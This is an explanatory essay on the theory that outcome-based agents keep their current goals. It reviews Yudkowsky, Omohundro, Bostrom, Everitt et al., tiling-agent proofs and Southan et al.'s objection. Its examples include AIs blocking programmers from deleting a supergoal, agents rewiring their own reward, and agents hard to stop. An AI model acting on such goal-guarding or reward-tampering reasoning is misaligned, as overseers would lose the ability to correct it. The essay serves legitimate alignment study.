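# The thesis that consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default

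## What the thesis says and where it came from

The thesis that consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default belongs to the theory of artificial intelligence. According to the thesis, an agent that chooses actions by their expected outcomes will normally turn down a chance to change its own goals, because it judges the change by its expected outcomes too, and it rates those outcomes by its present goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated the thesis in a few paragraphs on Arbital, an explanatory website with many pages on AI alignment. AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend.

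"Consequentialist" describes how such an agent decides, not whether it holds the moral theory of that name. In an example from Arbital, people go to the airport because they want to be in Oxford later, whether or not they like airports.

### Gandhi's pill and the paperclip maximizer

The first example in Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* is Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. He predicts that if he swallows it, his future self will act on that desire and more people will die. That outcome is bad by his current preferences, so he refuses.

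When Gandhi decides whether to take the pill, he judges the future by what he cares about now. He would be content with the murders after taking it, but that later contentment doesn't count in his decision.

Yudkowsky's other example is a paperclip maximizer, an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Suppose its engineers offer to rewrite it so that it wants staples instead. The agent predicts that the rewrite would lead to many staples and few paperclips. It rates that future poorly because it counts only paperclips, no matter how good its rewritten self would be at getting what it wanted.

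The paperclip maximizer can protect its code without valuing the code for its own sake, because an agent with that code makes paperclips, just as the traveller can dislike airports and still go to one. Yudkowsky therefore classes two policies as "convergent instrumental strategies", meaning that they help with almost any goal. The first is protecting one's utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The second is building only agents with similar utility functions. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued on much the same grounds that agents would tend to preserve their goals.

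### Wanting stability and having it

Yudkowsky writes that wanting stable preferences follows from consequentialism plus big-picture understanding, which is an agent's grasp of how its own code and goals affect what happens in the world. A chess program picks moves by where they lead on the board, but it doesn't model the fact that it runs on code somebody could edit, so it has no preference about being edited. If it did model this, and had goals that reached beyond the board, it would have an incentive to keep its preferences stable.

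To actually keep its preferences, an agent also needs skill at self-modification (changing its own code or goals), perhaps a great deal of it, or enough caution to avoid modifying itself until it has that skill. A less advanced agent may understand that its goals matter and still not know which rewrites, or which successors, lead to which results. Yudkowsky describes such an agent as seeing no improvement that would preserve its preferences, though it would want one if it were available.

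A paperclip maximizer's caution about changing its goal has limits, because it values the goal only as a means to paperclips and will risk it when the odds are good. Suppose a rewrite would double its output but has a one-in-ten chance of corrupting the goal and ending production. Expected output is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times the present level, so the maximizer accepts. After seven such rewrites, the chance that the original goal survives is below one half. So an agent can want stable goals and reason without error, yet still probably lose them. Under the first claim, the agent has an incentive to keep its goals stable, but how stable they actually are depends on how well it can engineer itself.

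### Consistency and stability

A decision system is reflectively consistent if it can approve the construction of a similar system. Reflective stability is a stronger condition. A property is reflectively stable if agents that have it approve only successors that also have it. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* also describes an agent as stable in some regard if its current way of thinking in that regard leads it to find any other way unacceptable.

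His example of an agent that meets the weaker condition but not the stronger one is a satisficer. It accepts any plan whose expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability) passes a set threshold. If the threshold is a hundred paperclips, a plan to build another satisficer like itself passes, which makes the agent consistent. But a plan to build a paperclip maximizer also passes, since the maximizer will make far more than a hundred, and the satisficer has no reason to prefer one plan to the other.

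A causal decision theorist, an agent that rates each act only by what the act itself causes, isn't even consistent. Demski's *Understanding Trust* cites Newcomb's Problem as an example. A reliable predictor puts a small sum in an open box, and puts a large sum in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take the closed box alone. After the prediction, the causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because its choice can no longer change what they hold, and it finds the closed box empty. Before the prediction, though, rewriting its own code would change what the predictor foresees. So if it has the chance then, it approves becoming something that isn't a causal decision theorist.

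The paperclip maximizer's goal meets the stronger condition, because under ordinary circumstances the agent approves only changes that leave it maximizing paperclips. The agent's other features need not meet it. For example, a paperclip maximizer that used causal decision theory would keep its goal but abandon that decision theory.

A stable preference can be good or bad. Yudkowsky added a note saying so to the *Reflective stability* page, because he expected some readers to start wishing for unstable agents once they saw that a paperclip maximizer stays a paperclip maximizer, or that causal decision theorists would build something saner than themselves. Gandhi and the maximizer use the same reasoning when they refuse to change their goals, though only Gandhi's refusal is reassuring. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) treats the choice of goal as the model case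 of a feature that can take several values, each of which the agent holding it would want to keep. This is a difficulty for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its makers correct it.

The words "by default" leave room for exceptions, which arise when adopting new goals would serve an agent's present ones. Mestroyer gave an example in a comment on erratio's *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (2010), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Alex has a talent for painting but cares only about how much good music people compose. Beth has a talent for composing but cares only about good paintings. They would want to trade goals, because Beth would then compose the music Alex originally wanted, and Alex would paint the pictures Beth originally wanted. A footnote in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which set out most of the argument long before Arbital existed, describes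 a second exception, involving threats. If you tell an AI whose goal is growth that you will destroy it unless it changes that goal, changing may be rational, though cheating would be better still if the AI thought it could get away with it.

### Creating Friendly AI

The Singularity Institute, now MIRI, released *Creating Friendly AI* on 15 June 2001. It is a nearly book-length design for an AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them. The design is based on a distinction between supergoals and subgoals. Supergoals are ends, and they are the source of all desirability in the system. A subgoal is desirable only to the extent that the AI predicts it will lead to a supergoal.

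In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the only top-level goal, or supergoal. Self-improvement is a subgoal because the AI predicts that improving itself will produce a more effective future AI, which will bring about more of what Friendliness aims at if it is Friendly. Without Friendliness, the improvement would not serve the supergoal, so the AI has a reason to keep its goals intact through every upgrade without a separate rule requiring it.

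Yudkowsky then asks why a self-modifying AI wouldn't modify its goal system. He answers that a Friendly AI wouldn't want to, because it predicts that its actions will follow from its goal system and will bring about what that system contains. Adding unFriendly content would probably lead to unFriendly events, which the AI rates as undesirable. He later used Gandhi as an example of the same reasoning.

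He thought a Friendly AI would reject arbitrary changes to its goal system but make justified ones, as any sensible person would. The designer's task is to get the AI to see bad changes as bad. Trying to stop it from changing anything is hopeless, because it has full access to its own source code and will eventually discard whatever it can't justify by its own goals. If the programmers replace its fast sorting algorithm with a slow one, it will restore the fast one as soon as it notices. It will likewise remove any inhibition they add that its own goals don't support.

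Yudkowsky found this reassuring. He argued that if an AI wants to be Friendly and its goal structure is coherent, each improvement in intelligence makes its Friendliness stronger. In his view, programmers should be glad when such an AI starts asking hard questions about what Friendliness is, and only those who rely on patches and constraints need to fear a smarter AI. But the argument is reassuring only if those conditions hold. The mechanism isn't specific to Friendliness, so an AI whose supergoal was slightly wrong would defend the mistake with the same growing skill.

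He knew this and worked through the case. An AI has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and is certain of all three. Its programmers try to delete G3. If the AI blocks them, its future self will pursue all three goals, so it predicts that all three of its current supergoals will be fulfilled. If it lets them go ahead, it predicts that only two will be, so it blocks them. He also wrote a comic version in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI sets about transforming the universe into copies of the programmer, and it declines to revise this goal because a revision would make the copies less likely.

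Yudkowsky's remedy was "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats its supergoals as hypotheses about something outside itself, what Friendliness really is, rather than as correct by definition. A goal that a programmer has written into the code is then evidence that the programmer thinks the goal is right, and the AI can weigh it like any other empirical evidence.

The AI does this weighing with ordinary probability theory. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI is 90% sure that some X is Friendly, so X is Friendly in 90,000 of 100,000 possible worlds and unFriendly in 10,000. The AI also expects its programmers to rarely be wrong, mistakenly calling X unFriendly in only 9 of the 90,000 worlds where it is Friendly. A conservative assumption is that they would speak up in just half of the worlds where X is unFriendly. If the programmers then type that X is unFriendly, the AI must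 be in one of 5,009 worlds, and the programmers are right in 5,000 of them. Its confidence that X is Friendly therefore drops from 90% to about 0.2%.

An AI of this kind has no motive to protect its current supergoals from correction, because they are uncertain and protecting them would get in the way of finding the right ones. It already treats its subgoals as open to correction. If it pursues a subgoal only because it expects it to lead to a supergoal, it can approve in advance a rule to drop the subgoal if that expectation proves false.

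This is consistent with the later thesis, because the AI would still refuse to stop aiming at whatever Friendliness turns out to be, and only its estimate of the target would change. But it also shows that an AI with a stable goal can in principle be correctable, if the stable part is the right sort.

Yudkowsky added that attaching numbers to goals doesn't achieve this. If the so-called probabilities merely rise and fall when certain events occur, the AI's real goal is whatever sets off those events. His comic programmer has similar trouble after his first attempt at a patch. The AI concludes that its true supergoal must be the programmer's satisfaction with the goal system, and it offers to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction. The AI therefore has to treat its makers' statements as evidence about something beyond both those statements and their approval. In 2001 Yudkowsky had a design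 for this but no working system to test it on.

### The pill after 2001

The murder pill appears in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He is answering people who declare Friendly AI impossible because a powerful enough AI could edit its source code and break any constraint. He replies that the ability to change one's motives doesn't give one a motive to change them. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he currently prefers that his fellow humans not die. A Korean translation of his draft on MIRI's website is dated 31 August 2006, so the example probably goes back at least that far.

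By 2010 the person refusing the pill in the example was Gandhi. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) used him in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* to argue that most utility functions would survive an AI's reflection on them, as long as the AI can correctly foresee the effects of its changes to itself. This condition anticipates the Arbital page's point about skill, and "most" corresponds to "by default" in the thesis. They still drew the hopeful conclusion that safety would require picking, from an enormous space of possible minds, one that prefers to be Friendly, rather than adding a conscience module to hold an AI back from what it prefers.

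In October of that year, erratio compared Gandhi with Charlie, who is severely depressed and certain that life is meaningless. Charlie refuses a pill that would cure him for good, because he doesn't want his future self to live under what he now considers a delusion. erratio asked why the two cases feel so different when Charlie reasons exactly as Gandhi does. Part of the answer must be that most people share Gandhi's preference but not Charlie's. The argument works the same whether or not a preference is worth keeping. An agent with several preferences can, however, give one up for the sake of the rest. Another commenter, Alicorn, observed that Charlie might agree to take the pill if he also cared about something else, such as a family whom his depression was hurting.

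Yudkowsky began pitching Arbital around the summer of 2014. Its page on the thesis is undated, but related pages suggest that it dates from around 2016. He last updated the page *Tiling agents theory*, on agents that build successors very similar to themselves, on 17 January 2016, and the page on reflectively consistent degrees of freedom dates from 9 March that year. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) also cites the definition of reflective stability as Yudkowsky 2016.

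Arbital's developers gave up the project in 2017. In its last years the site loaded slowly or not at all, and nobody could register or log in. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* describes how LessWrong's team worked with MIRI in early 2025 to move the public text, including roughly a quarter of a million words by Yudkowsky, into LessWrong's wiki. The paragraphs on Gandhi and the paperclip maximizer are unchanged there.

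## Why an outcome-based agent would keep its goals, and under what conditions

Gandhi and the paperclip maximizer are only two examples, but Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that the same reasoning applies very broadly. He expects sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted", including a tendency to protect their utility functions.

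Omohundro's argument starts with self-improvement. A system that pursues goals does better if it models and improves its own workings, and to do that well it must be clear about its goals. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a transcript of Omohundro's talk on the paper, gives the example of a chess player that should also play checkers. Before each action, it must decide how much each game matters, and a utility function settles the question. Once a system has such a function, changing it would make future versions pursue different goals. Omohundro therefore expects almost all systems to protect their utility functions, though he allows for a few exceptional ones that would want to modify them.

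Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the same tendency goal-content integrity and gives the same reason for it. He applies it only to final goals, since any intelligent agent will drop subgoals as it learns more. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. Nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, though they do it to avoid trouble. He also thinks that for software, keeping the goal is in a sense more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself or change bodies needn't care which copy lasts as long as some copy goes on pursuing the goal.

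Both arguments assume that the agent rates the future by its present goals and foresees how a changed version of itself would behave. Everitt, Filan and colleagues separated these assumptions in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and worked out what happens when one of them does not hold.

### Three ways of scoring the future

At each step in the model, the agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and a utility function gives the step a number between 0 and 1 based on the history so far. The agent adds up these numbers, multiplying each by a constant discount factor for every step of delay.

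Everitt and colleagues then add a second part to every action. Along with its move in the world, the agent chooses its utility function or its policy for the next step, where a policy is a rule that maps each history to an action. It can always keep the one it has. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a single policy can already specify a response to every possible history.

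The model assumes the agent can make any modification to itself at any time, which exaggerates what a real system could do. Everitt and colleagues reason that if an agent with this much freedom leaves its goals alone, a less capable agent with fewer opportunities to change them will too. That seems right for an agent that differs only in opportunity, but it doesn't follow for one with less foresight, because the model also assumes complete foresight.

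They compare three agents:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the goals it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present goals, but predicts its later actions as if no modification could affect them.
- A realistic agent scores the future by its present goals and predicts the actions its modified self would really take.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these agents differ. Let the discount factor be 0.9, so that a utility of 1 per step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that keeps its goal gets 0.6 per step, worth 6 in total. Suppose it switches instead to a goal that rates everything 1. It would still get 0.6 on the current step by the old goal, but only 0.1 per step after that, because its future self would be satisfied with anything and have no reason to make an effort.

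The realistic agent values the switch at 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.5 and refuses. The hedonistic agent scores every step by the new goal, so it values the switch at 10 and accepts. The ignorant agent expects to keep acting as it does now, so it values the switch at 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6, the same as keeping the goal.

| Agent | Goals used to score the future | Foresees its changed actions? | Keep | Switch | Decision |
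|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | Present | No | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Present | Yes | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps |

Even if the hedonistic agent predicted perfectly that its future self would do nothing useful, it would still value the switch at 10.

### What the theorems establish

Everitt and colleagues illustrate their theorems with a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It gets back the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility function is the latest reward. The designer wants it to look for good moves, but the agent discovers a bug in the interface that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with the constant 1.

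By Theorem 14, always making this kind of change is optimal for a hedonistic agent, since it then scores 1 at every step and no plan can do better. Afterwards, the agent only has to make sure nobody changes the function back. Everitt and colleagues consider this the most worrying failure, because in the worst case the agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its new state and is hard to stop. In milder cases, it might not mind being shut down.

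Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in the modification they make. The agent is therefore indifferent to typing the command, and it may do so by accident or damage its own circuits while doing something else.

Theorem 16 gives the positive result that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal under its original utility function. The chess agent, if realistic, predicts that a future self content with any move would win fewer games, so it does not use the command.

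The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent is choosing optimally now and considers adopting a policy that would make a poor choice after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation at least a small probability, that poor choice lowers the new policy's expected utility below that of the original. An optimal agent therefore doesn't adopt the new policy, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

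Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because they measure performance by the original utility function, which is what the agent maximizes. One could say much the same of the whole thesis. But somebody might build either of the other two agents by accident. A designer who thinks of the agent as standing outside its environment will typically build an ignorant one, and a designer who has it maximize whatever its utility function returns at each moment will build a hedonistic one. The theorems are useful because they show that an agent needs both present goals and foresight, and that being good at maximizing doesn't guarantee either.

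The theorem also improves on an earlier result. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proved that an agent which can choose its own next policy will keep the one it has. His proof makes the natural assumption that the agent changes only for a strict improvement, which he defends by asking why it would go to the effort for no gain. Under this rule, an agent keeps its current policy whenever the options tie. The ignorant agent in the example scores both options at 6, so it would keep its goal for that reason alone. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result does hold for ignorant agents. They drop the rule and show that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes however it settles ties. This means that every optimal policy in effect leaves itself alone, which is a guarantee a safety engineer would want and is stronger than Hibbard's result that some optimal policy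 does.

Both proofs require a constant discount factor. An agent that cared much more about today than tomorrow, but almost equally about day 30 and day 31, would want its later self to be more patient than that self will be, so it would have a reason to rewrite its own preferences about time.

Theorem 16 also covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a modified policy might be terrible in situations the agent never reaches. The theorem covers the agent's utility function but not the function's inputs. The chess agent's goal is reward, so it might tamper with the chess program to make it always report a win. The agent would then have stopped playing chess even though its goal hadn't changed.

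A realistic agent may also remove features its designers wanted. Designers sometimes make an agent take random actions so it learns more about its environment. These actions usually lower expected utility, so the agent may modify itself to stop taking them. If the designers let the utility function change as the agent learns, the agent will want to stop the learning, because it has no reason under its present function to serve a later one. Yudkowsky meant his external reference semantics to avoid this resistance to learning.

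### Outcome-based agents that don't maximize

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. An agent can choose by outcomes without doing that, as the satisficer does, but the case for its stability is then much weaker. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a LessWrong post, gives a theorem about how much weaker the case is.

The theorem assumes a fixed, finite set of possible outcomes. An agent faces an ordered list of lotteries, which are probability distributions over those outcomes, and picks one, perhaps at random. The post calls the agent consequentialist if its choice depends only on the list. This definition is very loose, since it includes an agent that always picks the third lottery on the list.

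Suppose the agent is a leader who must name a successor. The successor will face one of several situations, and the leader knows only how likely each one is. A candidate is faithful if, in every situation, it would bring about the same odds over outcomes as the leader would. The leader is reflectively stable if, whenever there is a faithful candidate, the leader's choice leads to the same overall odds as naming that candidate. The theorem is that a consequentialist leader is stable in this sense, however many situations there are, exactly when it maximizes expected utility, with further utility functions to break any ties.

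The post mentions an agent that picks whichever option has an expected value closest to 12. This preference isn't stable. As an invented example, suppose the agent must choose a successor, who will face either a choice between 12 and 20 or a choice between 0 and 4, with equal probability. A successor who shares the agent's preference would pick 12 in the first case and 4 in the second, for an expected value of 8. A rival who would pick 20 and 4 has an expected value of 12. The agent therefore chooses the rival, who doesn't share its preference. This can't happen with a maximizer, because a successor that does best in each situation also does best on average.

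The theorem is narrower than the thesis in that it compares how leaders and successors behave, without representing their values separately. The post also notes that people rarely choose their own successors. It suggests that choosing a thought is like choosing the agent one will be a moment later, but the theorem doesn't establish this, and the post offers it only as a hope for future work.

### When changing goals pays

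The succession theorem assumes that the leader's choice of successor doesn't affect which situation arises. Everitt and colleagues similarly assume that neither the agent's observations nor its utility depends on how it has modified itself. Under these assumptions, nobody reacts to the agent's goals, and merely having them does it no harm. If the assumptions are false, an agent may achieve its current goals better by giving them up.

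Bostrom lists four factors that can lead an agent to change its final goals deliberately, each of which violates this assumption. One is social signaling. Suppose a supplier will send a paperclip maximizer enough wire for a thousand paperclips on credit, but only if it can see that the maximizer values paying its debts for its own sake. Repayment will cost the equivalent of 200 paperclips. Without the new value, the maximizer would default, and the supplier, foreseeing this, would send nothing. Adopting the value therefore gains the maximizer 800 paperclips. Bostrom adds that agents able to change their goals openly could use this ability to enforce deals with one another.

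Others may also prefer that the agent have certain goals, and it can gain by satisfying or frustrating that preference. The threatened AI in *Creating Friendly AI* is in this position. An agent may also have a final goal about its own goals, such as to be motivated by compassion. Finally, an agent short of memory may delete part of its utility function if that part matters only in a situation that will almost certainly never arise, because the memory is more useful for something else.

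In a footnote, Bostrom considers an evidential decision theorist, which treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. It might adopt a goal of helping those agents, since this would be evidence that they will help it. But he notes that it could get the same result by acting as if it had that goal, without adopting it. The maximizer can't do this with the supplier, because the supplier can tell a real commitment from an imitation.

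People change their final goals more readily than this suggests. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake, though they may not like children at the time. They may want to become a person who cares in that way, or they may want the experience of being a parent, which includes this change in what they value. He also suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are.

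In all of Bostrom's cases with artificial agents, the agent still judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now, so the reasoning behind the thesis holds even where the usual conclusion, that the agent will keep its goals, does not. How often these exceptions arise depends largely on the agent's surroundings. An agent that nobody can inspect has little to gain from changing its goals to signal to others, but among many agents that can read one another's code, the gain might be so large that exceptions would be common and "by default" would mean very little.

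### Trusting a successor one can't predict

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, which is the assumption Everitt and colleagues would most like to relax. It is least realistic for the modifications an agent has most reason to make. A smarter successor is worth building because it will find actions its builder wouldn't have found, so the builder can't check those actions in advance. A theory of how agents trust their successors has to allow that they can't predict what those successors will do, which Demski calls the Vingean Principle. The trust must come from general reasoning about how the successor makes decisions.

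Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, found a problem with this kind of reasoning. They consider an agent that acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action serves its goal. The agent wants to build a successor with the same axioms and rule. It might reason that the successor will act only after proving that an action serves the goal, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that all the successor's actions will therefore serve the goal.

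The agent can't prove the middle step. Löb's theorem is that any set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if these axioms prove P, then P is true" only when it can prove P. If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, proving that statement would amount to proving that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. So the agent can't prove in general that its axioms lead only to truths, and it can't approve a successor that relies on them, even though the successor reasons exactly as it does.

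An agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms if its own axioms are strong enough to show that the weaker ones are sound. But that successor could approve only a still weaker one, so the axioms would get weaker with each generation. A comment on the paper's LessWrong announcement explains that self-modification shouldn't force an agent to change the mathematics it believes in or, worse, its goals. An agent stuck at this obstacle wants to keep its goals and may be an excellent reasoner, but it can't find an improvement that meets its own standard of proof.

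Later work found ways around the obstacle in particular settings. Soares and Benja Fallenstein showed that certain proof-based agents can approve successors similar to themselves, provided the agents can prove that their environment has some convenient basic properties. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares (2014) built on this result by showing that it applies to causal graphs (diagrams of which variables influence which others) with a specific structure.

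In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) has the agent prove that proofs of safety will exist in the future, whereas earlier attempts tried to prove safety directly. The agent therefore never has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that its successor will have proved it. Payor credits the idea to Giles, a LessWrong user who proposed it thirteen years earlier. The approach seems to achieve basic tiling, though people outside the system would still need their own reasons to believe what the system proves.

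An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't face the obstacle in this form. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that such agents would keep their properties. Demski sketches proofs that some of them would. The agents in these proofs use updateless decision theory, which means they take whatever action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in.

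The simplest of these proofs is for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy that includes a self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behavior without one. If rewards depend only on behavior, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Bostrom's exceptions violate this sort of assumption. Demski thinks any theorem of this kind needs one, because otherwise the environment could punish agents for staying the same. But the proof avoids the hard problem of trusting a later self, because the agent settles everything at the outset.

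A more realistic agent decides what to do as each observation arrives, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one of Demski's examples, an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then presses again. It gets $10 if it chose green both times, $5 if it chose red both times, and otherwise nothing. If the agent thinks there's more than a two-in-three chance that its other choice is red, it will press red, and may well end up with $5 instead of $10. It would do better to change how it makes decisions, while keeping its goal of getting as much money as possible.

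Demski's theorem for this kind of agent therefore assumes that such failures don't occur. It also assumes that each modification changes the agent's response to only one observation, and that the agent can estimate how good its later choices will be as accurately as if it already knew what they were. Demski compares this last requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and calls it almost a violation of the Vingean Principle. A theorem without this requirement would have to cover agents that are uncertain about the results of their own unfinished calculations, and Demski has only conjectures about those agents.

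## Whether rationality forbids dropping a goal

The theorems of Everitt and colleagues cover only agents that maximize expected utility. Omohundro and Bostrom make the broader claim that almost any intelligent agent will tend to preserve its goals, whatever they are. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that an agent can drop a goal on purpose without being irrational in any sense Omohundro and Bostrom can appeal to.

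Their argument depends on a distinction between means-rationality, adopting suitable means to an end, and ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* illustrates the difference with a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button is the only way to do it. If he intends to press it, his intentions are coherent, so he is means-rational. Whether he ought to press it is a different question, and philosophers who base reasons on what is valuable would presumably say no.

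An ends-rational agent might drop a goal that it found no good reason to have. But Bostrom can't assume that a superintelligence would be ends-rational, because he also holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis). He therefore has to show that means-rationality alone requires an agent to keep its goals, and Southan and colleagues argue that it doesn't.

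### The timing problem

Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She passed up no cake while she still had the goal, so she never had the goal and failed to take the means to it at the same time. Southan and colleagues call this the timing problem, and they think it arises whenever an agent abandons or changes a goal.

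One reader replied that if Ronya wants to minimize the number of times she is offered cake and doesn't eat it, she can see on Monday that keeping the goal leads to no failures and abandoning it leads to at least one. Southan answered that neither option leads to a failure. If Ronya abandons the goal, she later falls short of it, but by then it is no longer her goal.

The timing problem is harder to accept when the agent has to do something now to keep its goal. A critic of the paper adapted one of its examples to show this. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that her goal will vanish overnight, leaving the wall unfinished, unless she first presses a button that preserves it. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. By the reasoning about Ronya, Marian is never irrational, since she works toward her goal on the first day and no longer has it on the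 second.

The critic thinks Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is turning down something she knows is necessary for it. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to make sure you will later lack the means to your goal, as Marian would if she threw away her only brush. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the failure then comes only once the agent no longer has the goal.

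The critic replies that means-irrationality is not taking the necessary means to a goal, and doesn't require failing at the goal. This seems right. A sailor who takes every precaution but sinks in a freak storm hasn't been irrational. If he knowingly sails a leaking boat, he is irrational even if he reaches port.

The reason given for the exception also excuses too much. It would excuse a parent who wants her children to inherit her house, knows that they won't unless she writes a will, and never writes one. She is dead and has no goals by the time the house goes to someone else, so she too never fails at a goal while she has it. Southan and colleagues could reply that their exception doesn't cover her, because a will isn't a goal, but then they need another reason to treat the two cases differently.

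Their position is stronger if the agent loses the goal at the moment it decides. Many philosophers think means-rationality forbids only the combination of having an end and refusing the means one believes it needs. Someone who intends to catch a train but won't leave the house can fix this by leaving or by giving up on the train. On this "wide-scope" view, Marian does nothing irrational if deciding against the button is itself giving up on the blue wall. But if her intention to paint the wall lasts until evening, so does the forbidden combination.

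### What counts as having a goal

Southan and colleagues defend the distinction between the goal and the agent's own goal when they answer the delay objection and a related one they call the goal-first objection. Whether the distinction helps them depends on what it is to have a goal. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. Another critic thinks this leaves out desire. If you tell your boss that your goal is to finish a report you have no desire to finish, you are closer to lying than to having a goal. In this critic's view, a goal includes whatever makes an agent choose the actions it expects to achieve that goal, and the same mechanism would stop the agent from deciding to abandon it.

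A different reply separates what an agent aims at from how it adds up the future. Write V₀ for the agent's goal today, Vₜ for its goal at a later time t, and sₜ for the state of the world at that time. Two agents might both have the goal of making paperclips today and still differ in what they maximize:

- One maximizes the expected value of V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …, which scores every future state by today's goal.
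- The other maximizes the expected value of V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …, which scores each state by whatever goal it has at that time.

Saying that an agent "has the goal of making paperclips" doesn't specify whether it scores future states by its current goal or by whatever goal it has at the time. An agent of the first kind will normally protect its current goal. An agent of the second kind, which Everitt and colleagues call hedonistic, would switch to a goal that is very easy to achieve if it could.

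Some readers concluded that the paper must be about hedonistic or very short-sighted agents, but Southan rejected both readings. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips, and one of them also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that looks only at the next batch of paperclips has no reason to prefer either action, while an agent that counts all the paperclips it will ever make avoids the change. The paper's argument doesn't depend on how far ahead an agent looks. It also doesn't require that abandoning a goal satisfy anything, only that it leave nothing unsatisfied.

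Southan also suggested that an agent could judge the future by its current goal and still treat failure at that goal as irrelevant in any future where the agent no longer has that goal. This is hard to turn into a decision rule that leaves the agent indifferent. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that rain will ruin Marian's wall even if she presses the button. If she minimizes the expected number of failures at goals she has at the time, pressing scores 0.1 and not pressing scores 0, so she avoids the button. By this rule, she would be better off with no goals at all. If she maximizes successes instead, pressing scores 0.9 and not pressing scores 0, so she presses it. She is indifferent only if she ignores successes and is certain she won't fail.

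Southan's paper is about what rationality permits, not how to design an agent, so Southan need not adopt either rule. But anyone who builds an agent that chooses by outcomes has to give it some rule, and the obvious candidates all give the agent a preference about whether its goal changes.

### How far the objection reaches

In an online discussion of the paper, Southan conceded that preserving a goal can be instrumentally rational, and usually is, because it normally makes an agent more likely to achieve the goal. The paper argues only that abandoning a goal is not irrational, and it does not predict what any agent will do.

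This concession makes it harder to reject Bostrom's claim that agents will *tend* to keep their goals. People tend to take the shorter of two routes home, though nothing forbids the longer one. Similarly, if an agent usually has an instrumental reason to keep its goal and none to drop it, it will probably keep the goal most of the time, even if dropping it would not be irrational. To conclude that agents have no such tendency because rationality doesn't require them to keep their goals, Southan and colleagues would need to show that the reason for keeping a goal does not influence an agent that is free to drop it.

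Their warning against relying on human examples is more convincing. Gandhi's refusal of the murder pill seems obviously right, but part of the explanation may be that murder is wrong. Southan accepts that an agent who believes an act is wrong may have a reason not to become someone who does it. A person may also be worse off for abandoning a goal, which gives them a self-interested reason to keep it. An AI might have neither moral beliefs nor well-being, and Bostrom's claim is supposed to cover that AI too. So the case for goal preservation can't rely on the moral or self-interested reasons that help make Gandhi's choice look sensible.

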